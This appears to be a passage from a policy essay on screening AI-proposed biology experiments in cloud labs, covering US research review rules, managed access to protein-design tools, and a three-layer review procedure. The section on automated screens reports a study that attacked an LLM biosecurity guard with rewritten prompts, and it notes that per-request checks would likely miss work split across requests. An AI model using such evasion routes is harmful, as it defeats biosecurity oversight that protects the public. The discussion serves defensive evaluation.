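The independent body should finish its review within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days if the review is expedited for an emergency or a case critical to national security. The limit for an American export licence is also 90 days, and both limits exclude some of the waiting time. The independent body's time limit runs from when it receives the documents, after the institution has done its own analysis.

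A review of this length before every round would halt an automated laboratory. But parts of the policy would suit AI-proposed experiments better than export control does. Reviewers judge a project by its likely outcome, which they can do even if nobody intended any harm. An outcome counts as potential only if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", so a remote technical possibility is not enough. The independent body must also give intelligence and law enforcement agencies a chance to share what they know, which brings in some of the outside information a laboratory lacks.

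The researcher's duties continue after approval. If at any point the work might meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher has to stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This partly addresses the problem that nobody knows an experiment's result in advance. The policy punishes failure to recognise and report such research, so a researcher still has a reason to report a surprising result. In a cloud lab, software could pause the robots when a measurement crossed a limit set by the reviewers, but somebody would first have to choose the right measurement.

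The independent body may also audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their projects fall outside the policy. A laboratory could copy this by having a specialist examine a random sample of the experiments its software had cleared. Otherwise it would learn about false alarms from customer complaints, but very little about the hazards it had missed.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. But the policy does apply once a researcher proposes to create or modify a computer-designed biological agent. An AI system's suggestion therefore becomes subject to review at about the point where someone wants to order the experiment.

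The policy covers only biological agents, so it does not apply to hazardous chemical synthesis. Institutions with federal life-science funding must assess all their life-science research and report potentially dangerous privately funded projects once a year, but the government only encourages other institutions to do the same. The procedure is also too new to have a track record. When NIH issued its notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026, the agency was still working on implementation. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review groups. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous research continues until the new system is in place.

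### Managed access to biological AI tools

A laboratory can refuse to test an AI system's ranking of forty compounds, but by then the customer has already seen it. Managed access addresses this by starting earlier. When someone wants to use the AI tool, the developer checks who they are and decides which functions they can use.

Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, describe a check that NTI has developed for tools that design proteins to attach to other proteins. The user enters the target protein, the one the new design should attach to. Before the tool produces anything, the software compares the target with a database of proteins that are important to human health. It does this with a protein language model, an AI model whose representations of proteins reflect what they do.

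Checking what an AI tool was asked to do is easier than checking what it produced. The tool may design a protein unlike anything in nature, which would be hard to judge, but the target is usually a protein that biologists already know. A chemist could similarly check the goals customers set for AI systems when a customer wants an effect on something familiar.

Yassif and colleagues call this a proof of concept and don't report error rates. They think it would work better alongside trusted-access programmes, which give verified users more freedom. OpenAI has one for its GPT-Rosalind model and Anthropic has one for Claude Science. These programmes resemble the approval of trusted customers in export control and could exclude unfamiliar institutions for the same reasons.

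Managed access requires the developer to keep control of the tool. A company that runs its model on its own computers can turn a user away or withdraw access later, but someone who has downloaded an open model no longer needs the developer's permission. Yassif and colleagues find that biological AI models currently have almost no safeguards, particularly the open protein-design tools that many researchers use. A cloud lab therefore can't assume that anyone has checked a design before it arrives.

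### How well automated screens perform

Published error rates show how much a first automatic check could contribute. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes safeguards built for language models that assist with biology. One is a guard that reads a user's request and the model's answer and blocks either if it looks dangerous. It can search for keywords and near matches, compare meanings, and look for long genetic or protein sequences.

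They tested the guard on 60 prompts, of which 30 were harmful and 30 were safe, using keyword lists of three different lengths.

| Setting | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13 of 30 (43%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Middle | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Strict | 22 of 30 (73%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The strict setting caught four more harmful prompts than the middle setting and blocked eleven more safe ones. With so few prompts, even the middle setting's rates are uncertain. Its 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 77% for detection and about 1% to 22% for false alarms.

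Meng and Zhang then trained the language model to refuse dangerous requests, and attacked the whole system with a program that kept rewriting its prompts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 59.7% to 3.0%. In this second set of tests, average detection rose from 67% to 91% and false alarms fell from 27% to 3%. But the same two researchers built the safeguards, ran the attacks and measured the results, so an independent team with its own prompts might get different figures. The model was also fairly small, with 8 billion parameters.

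The results look weaker because hazardous work is rare. Suppose, as in the earlier base-rate example, that 1 proposal in 10,000 is hazardous, and that the guard performs as well on proposals as it did on prompts. At the middle setting, only about 1 alarm in 1,100 would be correct. At the strict setting, only about 1 in 5,900 would be, because the guard would flag so much harmless work. Even with the improved figures of 91% and 3%, about 1 alarm in 300 would be correct. A laboratory could reasonably use such a guard to choose which proposals a person reads, but it should not refuse a customer because of an alarm.

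The guard also screens text, and Meng and Zhang's study excludes systems that control laboratory equipment. It checks each request separately, so it would probably miss a programme split across several requests. The Ben-Gurion algorithm can assess pieces of a sequence together because the toxin sequence they might form is already known. To assess a series of experiments together, software would need a similar description of the dangerous endpoint, which may not exist for new research.

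Independent testing could give more reliable figures. In DNA screening, NIST will test software and suppliers itself instead of accepting their own reports. If an outside body tested experiment screens the same way, using cases the developers had not seen, laboratories could compare products and regulators could set a minimum standard. The test set would have to include whole series of experiments, and the body would have to keep the hazardous examples secret.

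### A procedure in three layers

The practices above could be combined in a procedure that checks every proposal automatically, has a person review the accumulated work at intervals, and sends a few cases to a specialist panel or the state. No source reports a trial of the whole procedure. The detergent maker's twenty-round campaign can serve as an example.

After the company opens an account, the cloud lab's compliance officer verifies that the company exists, looks it up on the government's lists and approves a campaign with a stated goal, forty ingredients and maximum quantities. Software then checks each round before the robots start. It compares the proposal with the approved limits, simulates the run for physical dangers, confirms that a verified supplier screened any synthetic DNA, and passes the AI system's written reasons through a text guard. If the software flags a mixture, the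 laboratory's own specialist reviews that mixture while the robots run the others.

After every five rounds, a specialist reads the whole log and asks whether the experiments still serve the original goal, and what somebody else could do with the combined results. A surprising measurement or a request for a new ingredient would bring the review forward. Suppose the AI system has started testing how well the enzyme survives months of dry storage, which has little to do with a hot wash. The company explains that it plans to sell tablets in hot countries. The explanation makes sense, so the specialist adds storage to the approved goal and asks the safety staff to check how the robots will handle the dry enzyme.

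The third layer is for customers whose explanations do not fit and for results that could do serious harm no matter who has them. The laboratory pauses the campaign, keeps the latest data and sends the file to a panel that can consult intelligence agencies and other laboratories. If the panel intends to refuse, it gives the customer as many of its reasons as it can, along with time to reply and a chance to appeal.

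An invented caseload illustrates the workload. A cloud lab runs 200 campaigns a year, each with twenty rounds of one plate, for a total of 4,000 plates. If the automatic checks flag 7% of the plates and a specialist spends twenty minutes on each, the first layer takes about 93 hours a year. Each campaign also has four programme reviews. At two hours each, these 800 reviews take 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If reviewers escalate 1% of them, the panel gets eight cases a year. When a round takes two days and each programme review takes one, reviews add at most four days to a 40-day campaign. A cloud lab with many small customers would need more reviewers for the same number of plates.

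Export control contributes mostly to the third layer, because its officials have long experience of combining intelligence with an applicant's file, settling disagreements between departments and explaining refusals. It also provides the initial customer checks and the idea of approving many transactions in advance. The automatic checks draw more on DNA screening and laboratory safety software. The programme review most resembles dual-use research review, but happens much more often than once a year.

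The programme review is also the least certain part. It depends on a specialist being able to tell, from a complete log, a hazardous line of research from an ordinary one that has changed direction, and none of the results above measures this. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers many real logs, mixed with a few that other specialists had written to resemble hazardous programmes, and counting the misses and false alarms. The test would need tight security because the invented logs could themselves be dangerous. Reviewing after five rounds, rather than two or ten, is also a guess, which the same experiment could check.

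Even a reviewer who did well in such a test would see only one laboratory's log, so finding a programme split among several laboratories would still require pooled records. Customers might agree to share a short description of each campaign, including its goal and types of measurement but not its results. Nobody yet knows whether these descriptions would be enough to recognise a split programme.
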